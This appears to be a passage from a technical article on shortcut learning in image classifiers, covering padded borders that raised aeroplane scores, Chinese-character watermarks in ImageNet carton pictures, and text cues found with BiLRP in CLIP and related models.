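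A photograph of 500 by 375 pixels shrinks to 256 by 192. It is 64 rows short of a square, so it gets 32 filled rows at the top and 32 at the bottom. The central crop removes 29 rows, 14 or 15 from each end, and leaves about 17 filled rows at each end. The amount depends on the shape of the photograph:

| Photograph | After shrinking | Filled rows at each end | Left at each end after the central crop | Share of the network's input |
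|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 450 | 256 × 230 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| 500 × 375 | 256 × 192 | 32 | 17 or 18 | 15% |
| 500 × 333 | 256 × 171 | 42 or 43 | 28 | 25% |
| 500 × 281 | 256 × 144 | 56 | 41 or 42 | 37% |

The corner squares used for training contained at least as much filler as the central crop, but in different places. For the 500 by 450 photograph, each corner square had 13 filled rows, while the central crop had none. For the 500 by 375 photograph, an upper corner square had all 32 filled rows from the top and 3 from the bottom, so each of the photograph's ten training versions contained 35. The training set had 115,300 squares, and fine-tuning used 15,000 batches of 256, so the network went through the set about 33 times.

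Each filler pixel copies the photograph's edge pixel in the same column, so the strip consists of vertical stripes. Trees and rooftops along the edge make the strip look like a barcode, while clear sky produces stripes so close in colour that they merge into a smooth band. In aeroplane pictures, the filler was mostly an even blue.

The researchers prepared the test pictures in the same way, so the network's test score included any effect of the strips. The network's average precision on aeroplanes was 88.08%, its second-best result, after "person".

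### The cluster that gave it away

Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through the network's heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing the strips. They had little reason to suspect the aeroplane class, because its heatmaps generally highlighted the body of the aeroplane and its outside-inside relevance ratio was low.

The average ratio can be low even if a group of pictures has high ratios. Suppose the box around the aeroplane covers 40% of each picture and positive pixels are spread evenly. A picture with half its relevance outside the box then has a ratio of 0.67. If one picture in ten had this ratio and the others had a ratio of 0.03, the average would still be below 0.1.

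SpRAy, the clustering method, picked out the aeroplane class because the gaps between its smallest eigenvalues were unusually large. The researchers then plotted the heatmaps in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar items close together. One small group, separate from the rest, came from pictures of aeroplanes against blue sky, and its heatmaps showed strong relevance along the top and bottom edges.

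The raw photographs also formed clusters, with aeroplanes flying in clear blue sky in one part of the map and aeroplanes on the ground in front of airport buildings in the other. A group of blue-sky pictures was therefore to be expected, but it was surprising that the heatmaps showed so much of the relevance on padding that was not part of the photograph.

SpRAy was also well suited to detecting the strips, because they are always in the same place. Each cell of its 20 by 20 grid spans about 11 by 11 pixels of the network's input, so 17 rows of padding cover the outermost row of cells and half of the next.

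Clark and colleagues object that heatmaps may highlight whatever is conspicuous. This objection applies less to the strips than to watermarks, because an even blue band has almost no edges and an edge detector would leave it blank. Even so, the heatmaps could only suggest that something about the strips mattered.

### Six ways to make a picture square

The researchers hypothesised that the network had learned to associate evenly coloured borders with aeroplanes. To test this, they made the test pictures square in six ways and compared the aeroplane scores. The baseline was copying the border, as in the original preparation. The table shows how the average score for aeroplane pictures changed with each of the other methods.

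| Method | What it puts at the edge | Average aeroplane score, compared with copied borders |
|---|---|---|
| Sky-blue fill | One even colour, sampled from a test picture | Slightly lower |
| Mirroring | A reflection of the nearby part of the photograph | Lower |
| Cropping to a square | The photograph itself, without filler | Lower than with sky blue |
| Random colour | One even colour, chosen at random for each picture | Considerably lower than with sky blue |
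| Random noise | Random pixel values | Lowest of all |

Filling the same area with random colour lowered the score less than filling it with random noise. Neither fill is related to the photograph, but the colour is even and the noise is full of fine detail, which suggests that evenness matters. Sky blue lowered the score much less than random colour did. Both are perfectly even and differ only in colour, which suggests that colour matters as well.

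In the two published example pictures of aeroplanes, the sky-blue fill raised the score slightly above the baseline, although it did not match the colour of the background. It also strengthened the relevance on the strips, or produced it where there had been none. The effect therefore does not require copied pixels.

The other two methods are harder to interpret. Cropping removes the filler, but it also removes a quarter of a 500 by 375 photograph, 62 or 63 columns from each side. It also enlarges what remains by a third. Aeroplanes are often wide, so some of the drop may come from missing noses and tails. Mirroring keeps the whole photograph, but its effect depends on what is near the edge, because mirrored clouds add structure and mirrored clear sky does not.

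Filling the border with colour also creates a straight seam where the filler meets the photograph, which copied borders lack. The researchers noticed that the network responded strongly to transitions between two evenly coloured areas. A seam between blue filler and blue sky is such a transition, so it may account for part of the response to the sky-blue fill.

### Pictures without aeroplanes

If the strips count as evidence for an aeroplane, adding them should raise the aeroplane score of pictures that show something else. The researchers repeated the test on all the test pictures not labelled "aeroplane". Mirroring, cropping and noise lowered the average aeroplane score, while filling the border with a matching uniform colour raised it comparatively strongly.

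This result is easier to interpret than the one for aeroplane pictures, where the copied border was often sky already and the sky-blue fill changed little. A street scene usually has a detailed edge, so a blue fill replaces streaks with an even band. The individual heatmaps also show that the network treated parts of the other objects as evidence against "aeroplane" and the even extensions as evidence for it.

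This experiment is similar to pasting the horse tag into the car picture, but on a much larger scale. The researchers also tried filling the same strip with other content, including noise and random colours, which the tag experiment did not do. Without those comparisons, they could have concluded only that the network responded to padding.

### Top and bottom, or left and right

To check the last property, the strips' position, the researchers split the pictures without aeroplanes into about 3,800 in landscape format, which need filler at the top and bottom, and about 900 in portrait format, which need it at the sides. Uniformly coloured strips raised the aeroplane score less in the portrait pictures than in the landscape ones.

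The researchers' explanation is that someone photographing an object in the sky tilts the camera upwards, which takes rooftops and other things near the ground out of the frame and leaves the top and bottom of the picture empty. A simpler factor, image format, may also contribute. If most aeroplane photographs are in landscape format, as four fifths of the other pictures are, the network rarely received an aeroplane with filler at the sides and had little chance to learn that such filler was useful.

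The heatmaps of aeroplane pictures showed strong relevance at the top and bottom and little at the sides. This is weak evidence that the classifier preferred filler at the top and bottom, because landscape pictures have no filler at the sides. Comparing landscape with portrait pictures gives better evidence, since both groups had filler, but the photographs still differ and portrait pictures may show different subjects. A stricter test would cut a square from each photograph, shrink it, and fill the gap at the top and bottom in one copy and at the sides in another.

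### What to call the cue

The researchers concluded that the network detected aeroplanes partly by even areas of constant, sky-like colour at the top and bottom of the picture. They found this cue in padded borders, but the padding had to have the right content, because a border filled with noise lowered the score. The border did not need copied pixels, since a sky-blue fill worked without them.

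That description is much more specific than the horse experiments could support, because the researchers varied the strip's contents as well as whether it was present.

"Sky-like" is the least certain part of the description, because the researchers used one shade of blue but real skies can also be white, grey or orange. The random-colour test could help without any new edits, since each of the roughly 4,700 pictures without an aeroplane received its own colour. Researchers could sort these pictures by colour and plot how much the aeroplane score changed. A peak at blue alone would support a narrow reading of "sky-like", and a broad peak over all pale colours would suggest that brightness matters more.

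The thickness of the strips also varies between pictures. A photograph of 500 by 450 pixels has no padding in the central crop, while one of 500 by 281 has more than 40 rows of it at both top and bottom. If the cue is a uniform area, thicker strips should have a larger effect.

### How much the network depended on the strips

The researchers inferred from the low outside-inside ratio that the network still recognised aeroplanes mainly by the aeroplanes themselves, and they describe the border effect as consistent but not dominant. The scores of the example pictures fell drastically in the noise test, but this does not necessarily contradict their conclusion, because noise can lower a score by more than the strips had contributed.

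Suppose an aeroplane picture has a score of 5, with 4 points from the aeroplane and 1 from the blue strips. If the strips are replaced with noise that contributes −2, the score falls to 2. Only 1 point of that drop comes from losing the strips. The other 2 come from the noise, which counts as evidence against "aeroplane". The published heatmaps fit this account. Under noise, the relevance on the strips disappeared, while the relevance in the centre, where the photograph was, stayed almost the same.

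The researchers reported only the aeroplane score, so it is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to aeroplanes. Noise is unlike anything in the training pictures and might lower the scores of many classes. A sky-blue fill might raise the "bird" score too. The network computes all 20 class scores together, so reporting them would have shown, without any additional pictures, whether other classes were affected.

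Average scores also do not show how many answers changed. If noise lowered the aeroplane score of every picture by the same amount, their order and the average precision would stay the same. The sky-blue fill may have disturbed the order more, because it slightly lowered the average score for real aeroplanes and raised it for other pictures. But a small average rise over thousands of pictures could still leave nearly all of them well below the real aeroplanes.

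The researchers warn that the network might produce many false alarms if used to watch the sky with a camera. That follows from their description of the cue, since a picture of empty sky has uniform, sky-like areas at the top and bottom even without padding. They did not report testing pictures of empty sky, which would have been a simple way to find out whether the cue alone could produce the answer "aeroplane".

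How the cue is described also affects the choice of repair. The researchers suggest changing the training data and the preprocessing in future versions. Aeroplanes often appear against a clear sky, and the filler widened the band of sky at the edge of the picture. Cropping every photograph to a square would remove the filler, but many aeroplane photographs would still have clear sky along their edges, and a retrained network could learn to use that instead. Training on more aeroplanes in front of hangars and trees, and on more empty skies without the "aeroplane" label, would weaken the link between clear sky and aeroplanes.

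## Chinese-character watermarks in ImageNet

Some ImageNet photographs already had marks on them when they were collected, whereas the strips in the aeroplane pictures came from how researchers prepared the photographs for the network. The most influential mark, a Chinese-character watermark, lies across the middle of the object. Anders and colleagues found it in "carton", the cardboard box class, by clustering VGG16's heatmaps.

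Many training pictures in the carton class have a line of Chinese characters across the centre. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) report in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that the characters name a carton factory or a contact person there, and that ImageNet pictures with Chinese watermarks come mainly from shopping sites in China. Many carton pictures also have a small mark in Latin letters at the lower right, such as a web address or a date.

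A calculation with assumed numbers shows why the characters are a useful cue for cartons. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, so a random picture has about a 0.1% chance of showing a carton. Suppose the characters appear in 30% of carton pictures and in one in a thousand pictures of every other class. A picture with the characters then has a 0.3 / (0.3 + 999 · 0.001) = 23% chance of showing a carton. The lower-right mark appears in many classes. If it were equally common in all 1,000, seeing it would leave the chance at 0.1%.

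The position of the characters also makes them hard to notice in a heatmap. Heat on a source tag in the corner of a horse picture looks wrong at once, but heat on characters printed across a box looks like heat on the box. Li and colleagues suggest this as one reason why earlier work had missed the mark. (They present it as their own discovery, but Anders and colleagues had described it in 2020.)

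The horse tag also appeared in test pictures, but none of ImageNet's 50 carton validation pictures has the Chinese characters. ResNet-50, a widely used network, recognised 48% of these 50 pictures, compared with 76% of validation pictures overall. Part of that gap may reflect how hard it is to tell a carton from other containers.

### Marks in other classes

Anders and colleagues looked for similar marks in the classes that their method ranked as most suspicious. For several of them, they copied the mark from a training picture and blended it into every validation picture of 100 classes:

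$$h(x)=(1-a)\,x+a\,z$$

Here $x$ is the original pixel, $z$ is the colour of the mark and $a$ is its opacity, which is zero outside the mark. The researchers then measured how much accuracy a VGG16 network lost. The table gives the results for an uncorrected network.

| Class | Mark | Evidence from the heatmaps | Effect of adding the mark to every picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre | A cluster with heat on the characters | Clear loss of accuracy |
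| Carton and many others | Small mark of the shopping site Alibaba, lower right | Heat on the mark in carton pictures | Small loss |
| Garbage truck | Watermark, lower left | A cluster far from the rest, with strong heat on the mark | Small loss |
| Stole | Rounded picture corners | A cluster with heat on the corners | Little or no loss |
| Jigsaw puzzle | Outlines of the puzzle pieces | Heat on the outlines | Collapse |
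| Mountain bike | Grey border with a watermark | The most distinct cluster at the input pixels | Not among the marks inserted this way |

The garbage truck result surprised the researchers because the heatmaps had highlighted the watermark so clearly. The watermark may still have raised the garbage truck score, since accuracy falls only when a watermark raises a wrong class's score above the correct one's.

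The researchers suggest that cropping removed the Alibaba mark from most training pictures. Its presence in many classes would have the same result, because a mark that appears everywhere is little help in identifying cartons. The rounded corners are also small and appear in only a few stole pictures. Those pictures all show the same person in the same blue stole, so the corners are difficult to separate from the rest of the picture.

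The jigsaw result is the most dramatic but the hardest to count as a fault. Many people would also label a photograph of a panda with puzzle outlines printed over it as a jigsaw puzzle. Anders and colleagues note that in many of the class's pictures, the outlines are the only feature that defines it. A network that ignored the outlines could not recognize those pictures as puzzles.

### How ImageNet-W adds a watermark

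Li and colleagues built a test set, ImageNet-W, to measure how much other networks use the carton watermark. They printed six Chinese characters, the word for "shortcut" three times over, on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. The characters are white, in an extra-light typeface, with an opacity of 128 out of 255. Each is 36 pixels wide, so the line covers 216 pixels of a picture's 224-pixel width. It starts two-fifths of the way down the picture.

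At an opacity of 128/255, each pixel under a stroke becomes roughly half its old value plus half white. A dark pixel with a brightness of 0.2 rises to 0.6, but a light pixel at 0.9 rises only to 0.95, and a white pixel does not change. The watermark is therefore almost invisible on a product photograph with a white background, so the test probably understates the effect of a mark that stays visible on every picture.

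The researchers mainly report how much accuracy a network loses over all classes, and how much it gains on cartons, when the watermark is present. They also report the average probability that the network assigns to "carton" over all the pictures. Without the watermark, this is close to 0.1%, as it should be for one class in 1,000. The table gives some of their results in percentage points.

| Network | Training | Accuracy without watermark | Accuracy lost with watermark | Accuracy gained on cartons | Rise in average "carton" probability |
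|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 76.1 | 26.7 | 40 | 7.56 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels, with patches swapped between pictures (CutMix) | 78.5 | 14.8 | 22 | 1.92 |
| RegNet-32gf | ImageNet labels | 80.8 | 14.1 | 32 | 3.74 |
| Vision transformer, B/32 | ImageNet labels | 75.9 | 8.7 | 34 | 1.20 |
| Vision transformer, L/16 | ImageNet labels | 79.6 | 6.2 | 34 | 0.82 |
| Vision transformer, H/14 | 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, then ImageNet labels | 88.5 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.35 |
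| CLIP, L/14 | Captioned web pictures | 76.5 | 4.4 | 12 | 0.01 |

ResNet and RegNet are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the picture. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and learns which patches should exchange information. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions.

In the researchers' main comparison, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points, while accuracy on cartons rose by an average of 26.7 points. They repeated the test on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs for the same classes, and got similar results. ResNet-50 lost 26.1 points there, although its baseline accuracy was lower.

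Adding the watermark raised the number of cartons that ResNet-50 classified correctly from 24 to 44 out of 50, so each picture accounts for two percentage points of accuracy. The newly correct pictures included cartons that the network had classified as a cradle, a printer or a modem. The same watermark also changed the prediction for pictures of a hen, an ostrich and a tiger shark to "carton".

### Why the accuracy loss overstates the carton effect

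The watermark also caused ResNet-50 to make errors other than predicting "carton". It lowered the network's accuracy by 26.7 points but raised its average "carton" probability by only 7.6 points. If the network predicted "carton" about as often as that probability suggests, those predictions account for a bit more than a quarter of the loss. The same calculation gives 14% for the smaller vision transformer and almost nothing for CLIP.

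The rest of the loss may occur because the watermark also raises the scores of other classes or hides parts of the object. The size of the loss is therefore a poor measure of how much a network relies on the carton watermark. The rise in "carton" probability is a better measure, because the training pictures linked the watermark to that class.

The two measures also separate the transformers from the convolutional networks. The larger transformer gained 34 points on cartons, close to ResNet-50's 40, but lost far less accuracy overall. A carton picture often already has a fairly high "carton" score, so a modest increase can change the answer, while a hen picture needs a much larger one. The transformer seems to have learned to associate the watermark with cartons, but too weakly to override a clearly visible hen.

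Training matters as well as design. The two ResNet-50 networks in the table have the same structure and learned from the same photographs, but mixing patches between pictures during training nearly halved the loss. The B/32 transformer was about as accurate as the ordinary ResNet-50 but lost a third as much. So neither the marked training pictures nor a network's accuracy determines how much the watermark affects it.

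The "Whac-A-Mole" of the title refers to repairs for one shortcut that increase reliance on another. Style transfer, for example, repaints training pictures like paintings so that a network cannot rely on texture. Watermarks survive because repainting keeps their outlines, and on white backgrounds it can make them easier to see. A ResNet-50 trained entirely on repainted pictures gained 52 points on cartons when the watermark was added. This suggests that the outlines of the strokes are a sufficient cue, even without their original colour and texture. When only the last layer was retrained, repainting raised the gain from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three pictures.

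### What happened when the text changed

Li and colleagues tested seven watermark texts on ResNet-50, keeping the colour and position fixed. Their table gives the loss of accuracy and the gain on cartons. The stroke counts below, which are approximate and follow ordinary handwriting, are an addition to the published figures.

| Text | Strokes | Accuracy lost | Accuracy gained on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
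| Chinese: "shortcut" three times | 57 | 26.6 | 40 |
| Korean: "shortcut" twice | 30 | 12.3 | 34 |
| Chinese: the numbers one to six | 19 | 6.1 | 22 |
| Japanese: "shortcut" | 16 | 2.7 | 18 |
| English: "shortcut" | 11 | 6.4 | 8 |
| English: "abcdefghijkl" | 18 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Arabic: "shortcut" | – | 7.8 | 4 |

The loss of accuracy was ten times larger for the first text than for the Japanese one, so the content of the watermark matters a great deal. The researchers conclude that the reliance is caused by the presence of a watermark and not its content, which is true in the sense that the network does not need the exact words from the training pictures. The figures better fit their other observation, that the effect is strongest when the text looks like the marks in the carton pictures, such as Chinese characters with complex shapes.

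The two Chinese texts are the most useful comparison because they share a script, typeface, colour, opacity and length of six characters. The Chinese numbers have a third as many strokes as the other text and had roughly half the effect on cartons. The Korean text had more effect than the Chinese numbers. In all four East Asian rows, more strokes went with a larger gain on cartons.

Stroke count does not fully explain the results, since the twelve English letters have about as many strokes as the Chinese numbers but gained two carton pictures instead of eleven. Latin letters are narrower, and many are round, whereas Chinese characters, Korean syllables and Japanese katakana each fill a square with mostly straight lines. Each row tests a single text on a single network, so the order of neighbouring rows could easily change with different words.

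In the English rows, the added text lowered the network's accuracy by about six points with little effect on "carton" predictions, which gives a rough estimate of the loss from printing any text across the picture. Subtracting this from the 26.6-point loss for the Chinese text leaves some 20 points, much more than the rise in "carton" probability can account for.

### Four scripts and twenty networks

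Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, looked for the other classes that Chinese watermarks affect. They made four marked copies of each of 998 ImageNet pictures, one each with Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits. Each mark was a random string of seven symbols, drawn from the script's 20 most frequent characters or from the ten digits. They then recorded all 1,000 class outputs of 20 ImageNet-trained networks for the clean and marked pictures.

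To measure how well an output separates marked pictures from clean ones, they used the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random marked picture produces a higher output than a random clean one:

$$A=\frac{1}{|M|\,|C|}\sum_{m\in M}\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(m)>f(c)\bigr]$$

$M$ is the set of marked pictures, $C$ is the set of clean ones, and $f$ is the output. The bracket equals 1 when the marked picture scores higher than the clean one and 0 otherwise.

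Suppose that the "carton" output is 1, 3 and 5 for three clean pictures and 2, 4 and 6 for three marked ones. The marked pictures score higher than one, two and three of the clean pictures respectively. That is 6 of 9 pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. If the mark had no effect on the output, the AUC would be about 0.5. If the marked pictures instead scored −1, −2 and −3, they would all score below every clean picture and the AUC would be 0.

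An output with an AUC of 0 separates the two sets as perfectly as one with an AUC of 1, but ranks them in the opposite order. The researchers therefore also use $d=\max(A,1-A)$, which they call differentiability and which ranges from 0.5 to 1.

The outputs distinguished pictures with Chinese marks from clean pictures much better than they did for any of the other three scripts. Besides "carton", the affected classes included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". For the other scripts, the highest-scoring classes were ones where text is expected, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Bykov and colleagues conclude that the response to Chinese characters is Clever Hans behaviour, while the response to other text may be legitimate.

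Monitors, brooms, aprons and safes are all sold online, which fits Li and colleagues' observation that the marked photographs come mainly from shopping sites. These classes may have marked training pictures of their own, or their outputs may share internal features with "carton" that respond to the characters. Counting the marks in each class's training pictures would help decide between the two explanations.

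### What 285 sensitive outputs means

Nearly all the networks had some outputs that reacted strongly to Chinese marks. GoogLeNet had the most, with 285 of its 1,000 outputs. The AUC does not measure whether the watermark could make GoogLeNet give any of those 285 answers wrongly.

An output with a high AUC responds substantially to the mark. If the output's values across pictures follow a bell curve and the mark raises them by one standard deviation, the AUC is 0.76. A shift of two standard deviations gives 0.92, and a shift of 2.3 gives 0.95.

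But the network's answer is the class with the highest output, and a watermark can raise an output a lot without making it the highest. Suppose that a picture of a crate has outputs of 6 for "crate" and 1 for "broom", and the mark raises "broom" to 4. The "broom" output may have an excellent AUC over many such pictures, but the answer is still "crate". The network's probabilities also depend only on the differences between outputs, so raising every output by 3 would change no answer, although every output would then have a high AUC.

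The count also includes outputs that go down, because $d$ treats increases and decreases alike. Bykov and colleagues examined the classes with the lowest AUC and found outputs that were reliably lower when Chinese characters were present. They describe these as detecting the absence of Chinese watermarks, and they did not find such outputs for the other scripts.

Ordinary training could produce such outputs. Training on a watermarked carton picture raises the "carton" output and lowers the competing outputs. If a competing class has few watermarked pictures, the network can learn that Chinese characters count against it. "Evidence against the class" is therefore a safer description than "absence detector". The characters could also lower an output by covering part of the object, and a line of them covers more of it than a line of digits does.

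### Chinese characters or dense strokes

Based on the two studies, these networks probably do not respond to writing in general. Latin letters barely affected the "carton" answer, and in the 20 networks, the outputs that picked out Latin text were mostly for classes where text normally appears.

It is harder to tell whether the cue is Chinese characters or any dense set of strokes in a translucent overlay, because the comparison by Bykov and colleagues changes the script and the amount of ink together. At a font size of 30 pixels, seven Chinese characters form a line about 210 pixels long, while seven Latin letters take up perhaps half of that. The Chinese marks therefore cover more of the picture and have more edges.

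The width of the marks also limits what the test shows about position. The researchers placed each mark at random but kept it fully visible. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a 210-pixel line can move only 14 pixels sideways, although it can move almost 200 pixels up or down. The outputs still separated the Chinese marks well, so the characters do not have to be at centre height to produce the response. By contrast, nobody moved the horse tag. The results do not show whether a short Chinese mark would work equally well on the left and on the right.

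The results from changing the text somewhat favor dense strokes as the explanation, since Korean syllables worked well and simple Chinese numbers worked less well than complex characters. But Korean syllables resemble Chinese characters in their square outline and straight strokes, so a network that had learned a rough idea of Chinese writing might respond to them too.

An overlay of invented characters would separate these explanations. Someone could rearrange the strokes of real characters inside each square so that the result belongs to no script, while keeping the number, thickness and directions of the strokes and the overlay's colour, opacity and position. If the invented characters raised the "carton" probability as much as the real ones, the network would be responding to the strokes, and "Chinese-character watermark" would describe the cue's origin rather than the feature the network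 uses. If the effect fell sharply, the arrangement of strokes in real characters would matter.

A second version could replace the characters with squares of plain cross-hatching. A third could print the real characters in opaque white to test whether translucency matters. The useful measure for each version is the share of the original effect that remains, as with the altered horse tags.

Li and colleagues argue against simply deleting the watermarked pictures, partly because an automatic detector may work for English watermarks and fail for Chinese ones. Deletion would also remove many photographs from Chinese shopping sites, which could make networks worse at recognising products from China. If dense strokes are the cue, even a perfect detector of Chinese writing would miss other overlays that have the same effect.

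### Results from 2026

Ordinary vision transformers trained on ImageNet still show the watermark effect. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) tests transformers with an altered attention step, the part of the network in which image patches exchange information. All the altered models lost less accuracy on ImageNet-W and gained less on cartons than the unaltered ones, which shows that a change in design can reduce the effect. The comparison does not cover the large multimodal models now in general use. *SwordBench* (2026) borrows the overlay from ImageNet-W but uses it to spell out class names, which tests a different kind of cue.

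*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes an experiment with a planted Latin-script watermark, a translucent "© PHOTOSTOCK". The pictures were made by pasting cut-out waterbirds and landbirds onto photographs of water or land. The background matched the kind of bird in 95% of the training pictures, and the watermark matched it in 90%. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, trained further on these pictures, reached 98.9% accuracy on new pictures with the same correlations. Its accuracy was 66.5% in the group where it did worst.

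The network relied on both cues, though more on the background. Training it to ignore the background lowered its accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and training it to ignore the watermark lowered its accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. These figures are averages over five training runs, so they are stronger evidence for the Whac-A-Mole pattern than a difference of three carton pictures.

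The planted mark shows that ResNet-50 can learn a Latin watermark when the watermark helps predict the label. Its much stronger response to Chinese characters in ImageNet therefore likely comes from its training photographs, not from Chinese writing being easier for such a network to detect.

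## Watermarks and logos in models trained on captions or without labels

Most of the networks in the ImageNet experiments learned from class labels. A label such as "carton" contains no information about writing in the picture, so a network can learn only that certain strokes tend to appear in images of that class. Captions, however, often repeat words visible in the picture. A photograph of a van with "Miller Bakery" on its side may well be captioned "Miller Bakery delivery van". A model trained on such images and captions can learn what the written words refer to.

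### Learning from captions and learning from crops

CLIP, from OpenAI, has one network for pictures and another for texts. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called a representation. During training, CLIP receives a batch of pictures with their captions, and training adjusts both networks so that each picture's representation is more similar to that of its own caption than to the others. The penalty for picture $i$ is

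$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the scaled similarity between picture $i$ and caption $j$. Suppose the bakery van scores 3 with its own caption and 1 and 0 with two others. The fraction is 0.84 and the penalty is 0.17. If the picture network also registers the words on the van, and this raises the 3 to a 5, the penalty falls to 0.02. Training therefore rewards a picture network that makes use of lettering. SigLIP, from Google, learns from captions too, but it judges each picture and caption separately as a match or a mismatch.

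Self-supervised models use no text. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each picture by cropping, recolouring and blurring it, then learns to give the two copies similar representations and different pictures dissimilar ones. Barlow Twins also learns to give altered copies of a picture similar representations, but it uses a different method to avoid giving every picture the same one. Meta's DINOv2 learns to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on other crops of the same picture.

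A self-supervised model could learn the shape of the word "church" if that helped it match two crops of an image. But it could connect the word to churches only through photographs that show both, such as a church with a signboard.

### Dividing a similarity between two pictures

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, checked whether CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and PubMedCLIP relied on misleading cues. PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and captions. The researchers call all four models unsupervised because nobody had sorted the training images into classes. The figures below come from the 2024 preprint, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*.

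These models have no class score for a heatmap to divide. The researchers instead explained the similarity $y$ between two pictures $x$ and $x'$, which is the sum of the products of their representations $\Phi$:

$$y=\sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$$

Their method, BiLRP, runs LRP once for each number in the representation, on both pictures, and multiplies the results. The contribution of patch $p$ in one picture together with patch $q$ in the other is

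$$R_{pq}=\sum_k R_p\bigl(\Phi_k(x)\bigr)\,R_q\bigl(\Phi_k(x')\bigr)$$

Suppose two pictures each show a truck and a logo, and the model represents each picture with two numbers. The first picture's numbers are 1 and 4. The 1 comes from the truck, and the 4 is 1 from the truck plus 3 from the logo. The second picture's numbers are 2 and 3. The 2 comes from the truck, and the 3 is 1 from the truck plus 2 from the logo. The similarity is 1 · 2 + 4 · 3 = 14. The two logos together contribute 3 · 2 = 6 of this, more than the two trucks, which contribute 1 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 3. The other 5 comes from pairing a truck with a logo.

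The published drawings show the results as lines between matching patches, leaving out lines with values close to zero.

### The garbage truck logo

Some ImageNet pictures of garbage trucks have a text logo in the lower left corner, which Anders and colleagues had already found in VGG16's heatmaps. In the published examples, CLIP's similarity between two such pictures came largely from the logos, while SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' came from the trucks. This partly answers Clark and colleagues' objection that conspicuous marks show up strongly in any network's heatmaps, since the logo was equally conspicuous for all three models, but a handful of picture pairs is weak evidence.

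Kauffmann and colleagues therefore also tried an insertion test. They trained a linear classifier on top of each model's representation to distinguish eight kinds of truck, including minivans, fire engines and garbage trucks. For comparison, they included a network trained with class labels. All four networks had the same ResNet-50 design. They then added a logo like the one on the garbage truck pictures to all 400 test pictures.

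| Model | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy with logo |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Trained on class labels | 83.8 | 83.2 |

(The text of the preprint's supplement gives CLIP 86.6% on the original pictures, but the tables give 85.0%.)

CLIP's drop in accuracy amounts to 18 pictures. With the logo in place, its classifier made 78 errors, and in 43 of them (55.1%) it answered "garbage truck". That share was below 15% for the other models. If the logo had hurt accuracy only by hiding part of the truck, the other models' accuracy should have dropped too, and CLIP's errors should have been spread over more classes.

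But CLIP could have produced this result without reading the logo. The classifier on top of it learned from ImageNet pictures in which garbage trucks had such a logo. It could have linked the logo's trace in CLIP's representation to garbage trucks regardless of what the words referred to, much as the Fisher vector classifier linked a source tag to horses. The researchers did not insert any other text as a control, such as nonsense words, another script or another firm's logo.

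They reduced the logo's effect by deleting the feature maps that responded most to text in an early layer of CLIP. A feature map is the grid of outputs that one filter produces across the picture. Deleting one map raised accuracy on the logo pictures from 80.5% to 83.8%, and deleting five raised it to 85.0%, with no loss on the original pictures. Deleting 20 lowered accuracy on both sets to 81.2%. In CLIP's ResNet-50, each output of this layer depends on a window of only 11 by 11 pixels, enough for a small letter or part of one. The logo's effect therefore passes through detectors of small strokes in this early layer. Any lettering would pass through them too, though, and later layers could still combine the strokes into words.

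Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that such effects come more from how these models learn than from the data. The truck experiment only partly supports this, because CLIP differs from SimCLR and Barlow Twins in both its training images and its training method.

Models trained without captions also relied on misleading cues. In a test with 16 kinds of fish, SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded to the person holding the fish. The researchers then kept only pictures with people and weighted the classes more equally, so that a person no longer helped to predict the kind of fish. SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6%, and that of Barlow Twins from 83.1% to 75.6%. The researchers attribute this to cropping, because a person in the middle of the picture appears in most crops, and the models can match the crops by the person alone. A logo in the corner often falls outside the crop, which may be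 why these models ignored it.

### Annotations on X-rays

Accuracy fell further in a test on X-rays with printed annotations. The researchers combined scans without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with a mixed collection hosted on GitHub, and trained a linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases) was 88.6%. On the GitHub scans alone, balanced accuracy fell to 75.2%, and the share of COVID-negative scans it flagged as positive rose from 14% to 40%.

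Both measurements used the same classifier. The test set had 70 negative scans, 45 from the NIH and 25 from GitHub. The classifier was right about every NIH scan, so all ten false alarms were GitHub scans. The false alarm rate was therefore 10 out of 70 overall but 10 out of 25 on GitHub scans. Including the easy NIH scans hid how poorly the classifier did on the GitHub scans.

BiLRP traced the similarity between COVID-positive scans to text-like annotations. The classifier inherits this directly, because its score is a weighted sum of similarities to the training pictures $x_i$:

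$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\langle\Phi(x),\Phi(x_i)\rangle+\theta$$

About 94% of the negative training scans came from the NIH. In the heatmaps, annotations in the upper right corner counted as evidence against COVID-19. The negative scans from GitHub had different annotations, which plausibly explains the false alarms. But scans from different hospitals also differ in equipment and patients, and the researchers did not erase the annotations to measure how much of the loss in performance they caused.

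### Class names as watermarks

*SwordBench* tests written words more directly. It uses the translucent overlay from ImageNet-W to print the name of one class on pictures of another. It covers ten ImageNet classes and leaves CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 unchanged, training only a small classifier on top of each. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost.

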